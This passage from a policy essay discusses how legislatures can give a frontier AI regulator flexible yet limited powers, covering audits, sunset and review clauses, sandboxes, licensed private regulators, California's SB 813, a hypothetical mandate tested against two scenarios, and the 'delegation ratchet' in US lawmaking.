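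When the duty is open-ended, a company can write an undemanding safety plan and follow it faithfully. Illinois requires yearly independent audits, and DLA Piper (2026) described this in July as the only such requirement in an American AI law. But the auditors mainly check compliance with the act, so a weak plan might still pass. In June, Anthropic published a stronger version of the audit, in which outside evaluators would state whether they disagreed with the developer's own risk estimate (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026).

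### End dates, reviews and sandboxes

A sunset clause can open every part of a mandate to change, including its jurisdiction, because the law expires unless the legislature renews it. But legislatures sometimes renew laws without much thought, and reviews often become a formality when the law has no expiry date. Drafters can reduce the harm from a lapse by letting only some powers expire. For example, the power to block a model might end after five years while the testing staff kept working.

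A review clause is also easy to weaken. As it stood in June 2026, California's SB 813, a bill on outside assessment of AI, would have required a new commission to review its standards at least once a year. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires an existing agency to review its criteria "regularly".

Regulatory sandboxes mostly help with methods, since officials can watch a new product in use before they write rules for it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an influential sandbox for financial companies in 2016. However, sandboxes attract volunteers with products to sell, and a trial with a few hundred customers reveals little about rare disasters. Officials may also learn that a definition is wrong and have no power to change it, as under the EU's AI Act. A statute could require the regulator to respond to each trial's findings within six months by changing a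 rule or explaining why it had not. The June version of SB 813 allowed voluntary pilots to test the standards themselves, but the final law does not mention such pilots.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark would let private companies compete to invent methods of regulation. Their system would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars.
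2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Every company in the industry has to hire a licensed regulator, and may switch to another.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and can fine them.
5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because each would have to achieve the outcome the government set.

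In an example about biological weapons, the government would start with the general principle that a licensed testing company must provide high confidence that the strongest known attacks could not make a model help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. A panel of experts would decide what counted as high confidence and revise that standard as attacks improved. The government would also set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed tester. The law would not name a test, so nobody would have to amend it when a test stopped working.

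Hadfield and Clark expect this market to attract money and engineers that a government could not. They also describe several ways it could fail. A private regulator might go easy on the companies that pay it. Credit rating agencies did much the same job before the 2008 crisis, with legal protection against liability for their mistakes and no formal government oversight. Before two 737 MAX airliners crashed, the Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to check the work. Legislators might also start dictating methods themselves after an accident.

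Frontier AI may have too few companies for the scheme to work well. If three private regulators shared five developers, at least one would have a single client and would lose all its income if that client left. Hadfield and Clark argue that a government would find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies. That advantage disappears when there are only about five companies to watch. (Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to buy these services.)

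California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, adopts part of the idea. A state agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, and applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods. The organizations may take payment from the companies they assess, but the amount cannot depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors.

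However, no developer has to hire one of these organisations. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but need not accept its conclusions, so developers have less incentive to pay for one. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed the auditor registry, calling the supply of qualified AI auditors "virtually non-existent". The 2028 deadline leaves some time for that supply to grow.

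### An invented mandate and two surprises

A legislature could combine several of these tools. The hypothetical mandate below fixes the purpose and limits of a frontier AI regulator in statute and leaves thresholds and tests to rules.

| Part | What the statute fixes | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reduce the risk that AI causes mass death, damage on the scale of a major disaster, or a lasting loss of human control. Courts must interpret the other parts in light of this purpose. | Nothing |
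| Coverage | Only companies whose AI could cause such harm by itself | Thresholds, which it may raise, lower or replace |
| Duties | Assess the danger, keep it low, report serious incidents and allow testing | How low the danger must be, and which incidents are serious |
| Tests | The regulator must publish its reasons and drop any test that no longer tracks danger. | Every test and passing score |
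| Urgent changes | A new rule may apply at once, but it ends after 180 days unless the regulator has completed public comment. | When a change is urgent |
| Limits | No control over prices or opinions. Any ban on a release beyond 60 days needs a court's approval, and the power to ban ends after five years. | Nothing |

Suppose the regulator first covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A small company then uses 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a fiftieth of that amount, to train a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The regulator does not cover this company because its training run is below the threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pretraining compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong.

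Lowering the threshold to 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> would cover this company, but also many others with harmless models. The regulator would do better to cover any model that passes its test of dangerous biological skill, however little computing went into it. It could do so within weeks under the urgent power. It would then have 180 days to take comments and build a record that could survive a lawsuit.

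Discovering the problem is harder. The company was below the threshold, so it had no duty to report anything or allow any tests. The draft lets the regulator change its rules but gives it no reliable way to learn that they need changing. The statute also needs to let the regulator test any model on the market and question any developer. Even then, if the company had published the model's weights, no rule would enable the regulator to recall the copies.

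The second surprise comes from many agents interacting. Two thousand hospitals and wholesalers buy medicines through AI agents, each built on one of three models whose developers are covered. Each agent passes its tests when tested alone. When a factory closes for a week, every agent detects falling stocks and orders extra. The agents then respond to one another's orders by buying even more. Within days some hospitals have years of supply and others have none, and patients start to die.

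The law's purpose covers this, and the regulator can change its tests to require developers to run their models in large groups. But the danger also depends on how the two thousand buyers set up their agents. None of them could cause a disaster by itself, so the statute bars the regulator from giving them any duties. The words "by itself" were included to protect small businesses, and only the legislature can remove them.

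If the drafters had written "cause or contribute to" instead, the regulator could cover almost any business that uses an AI agent. Courts might doubt that the legislature meant to give it power over so much of the economy. A compromise would require contributors only to share records after an incident and to pause their agents when ordered. The regulator could replace a bad threshold in the first surprise, but in the second, the limit that made the delegation acceptable also locked in a mistake about jurisdiction.

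### The delegation ratchet

Congress may find flexible powers hard to take back. *Delegation Running Ratchet*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, develops a point that Justices Gorsuch and Barrett raised in November 2025, when the Supreme Court heard the case on President Trump's tariffs. Congress can grant the president a power with a bare majority and the president's signature. If it later passes a bill to take the power back, the president will probably veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Gorsuch called this a "one-way ratchet" towards executive power.

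If every member votes, granting a power takes 218 votes in the House, while taking it back over a veto takes 290. In the Senate, the filibuster means that granting a power usually takes 60 votes, while overriding a veto takes 67. The essay's contrast between a bare majority and two thirds therefore fits the House better than the Senate. The problem is much the same if Congress grants the power to a cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss.

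Congress was once better protected because some laws included a "legislative veto", which let one or both chambers cancel a particular use of a power without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1983. Congress could also give powers to independent agencies, whose leaders the president could not dismiss at will, so the president had less reason to defend those powers. *Trump v. Slaughter* has since removed most of that protection.

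One of the essay's remedies is an automatic time limit. A 1974 trade law, for example, lets the president impose certain import charges for only 150 days unless Congress extends them. The National Emergencies Act is weaker because Congress has to pass a resolution to end an emergency, and the president who declared it can veto the resolution.

Congress's other remedy is to refuse to fund the use of a power. The president can veto the spending bill, but a veto does not provide the money. This remedy works less well if an agency is funded by fees, so a regulator funded by fees on AI developers would be safer from budget cuts but harder for Congress to restrain.

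According to *Delegation Running Ratchet*, powers given to courts, states or private parties do not raise the same problem, since none of them can veto a bill. Hadfield and Clark's regulators are private, but in a federal version the officials who licensed them would probably answer to the president, who does have a veto.

This ratchet affects who holds a power but does not necessarily make rules stricter. A president who disliked AI regulation could veto a bill returning control of the thresholds to Congress, and then raise them until they covered nobody. An end date would not prevent that, though it would eventually force Congress to reconsider the arrangement.

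### Objections to flexible powers

Officials may look for reasons to use any power they have, a risk Winter and Bullock acknowledge. They argue that it would be short-sighted to weaken regulators on purpose, that elected politicians can supervise regulators, and that reporting rules, hiring and testing do not lend themselves to abuse. This is a good defence of building capacity, but it does not cover a power to rewrite thresholds or block releases, which needs firm limits in the statute.

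Flexibility also moves decisions away from elected legislators. Winter and Bullock accept that it often conflicts with democratic legitimacy, for instance when an agency skips public comment to save time. They reply that an unprepared government may act even less democratically in a crisis.

Some decisions about values can also look technical. Hadfield and Clark cite an international standard on bias in AI. It offers statistical measures of unfairness, though courts normally decide what is unfair by applying discrimination law to the facts of a case. The invented mandate has the same weakness, because it lets the regulator decide how low the risk of mass death must be. A legislature could set that level itself and leave only the measurement to experts.

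A government might use flexible powers to punish its critics. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which they thought the government appeared to be using powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in contract talks. Yet a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. Winter and Bullock suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. They also favour abilities, such as skill in testing models, that protect the public without making it much easier to threaten people.

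Companies face more uncertainty when officials can change the rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, but that any threshold in law should still be changeable. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by promising a year's notice of routine changes and making immediate changes only in emergencies. It could also change tests more freely than duties, since a new duty might require a company to replace a data centre, which costs more than replacing a test.

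Finally, regulated companies may shape the updates, because they know the most about the technology. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised the company's leaked draft bill as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could prevent stronger rules later.

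Companies can influence a fixed statute too, as that draft shows, but a flexible mandate gives them many more chances to do so, and the public is less likely to notice a change to a test than a vote on a bill. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers may expose a rule that favours a rival, but not one that suits all their companies.

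### How much lead time a flexible mandate keeps

In the earlier worked model, a regulator took four years to set up, three to build capacity and one for the remaining rules. If AI then develops in an unexpected way, a regulator with a flexible mandate might have to repeat only the fourth year's work. A regulator with a rigid mandate would keep the same staff and equipment but could not use them fully until the legislature acted.

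The estimate of three years saved is somewhat generous because some skills are specialised. A biologist who tests whether a model can help make a pathogen may not know how to test thousands of purchasing agents. But people who have learned to get honest answers from developers, handle secret data and design a fair test can apply those skills to a new danger. Detailed rules are much harder to reuse because they contain the assumptions that failed.

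Winter and Bullock think hiring is the most important part of this capacity. They suggest recruiting more talent than present rules require and keeping a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Hiring will be hard while AI companies pay far more than governments. Funding also varies widely between countries. Winter and Bullock estimate that Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much as its American counterpart.

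*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that Britain might keep its institute separate from a future regulator, which would enforce rules and adapt them as AI changed. The institute would advise the regulator but could still work with companies on research, which might be harder if it could also punish them. Its expertise would then survive even if the regulator's mandate failed. But the institute would depend on companies' goodwill unless the regulator could demand access for it.

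An agency with few clear duties may not last long enough to use its flexibility. Legislators have little reason to fund a body that seems to be waiting for something to happen, and skilled testers may leave if nobody acts on their findings. A vague mandate also makes it legal for new leaders to do very little.

The statute should therefore include some duties that are likely to remain useful however AI develops. It could require the agency to test the most capable systems every year, investigate serious incidents, and tell the legislature which rules no longer fit. The staff would have regular work, and legislators could see what the money paid for. These duties would make the agency harder to neglect, though a government determined to close it still could.
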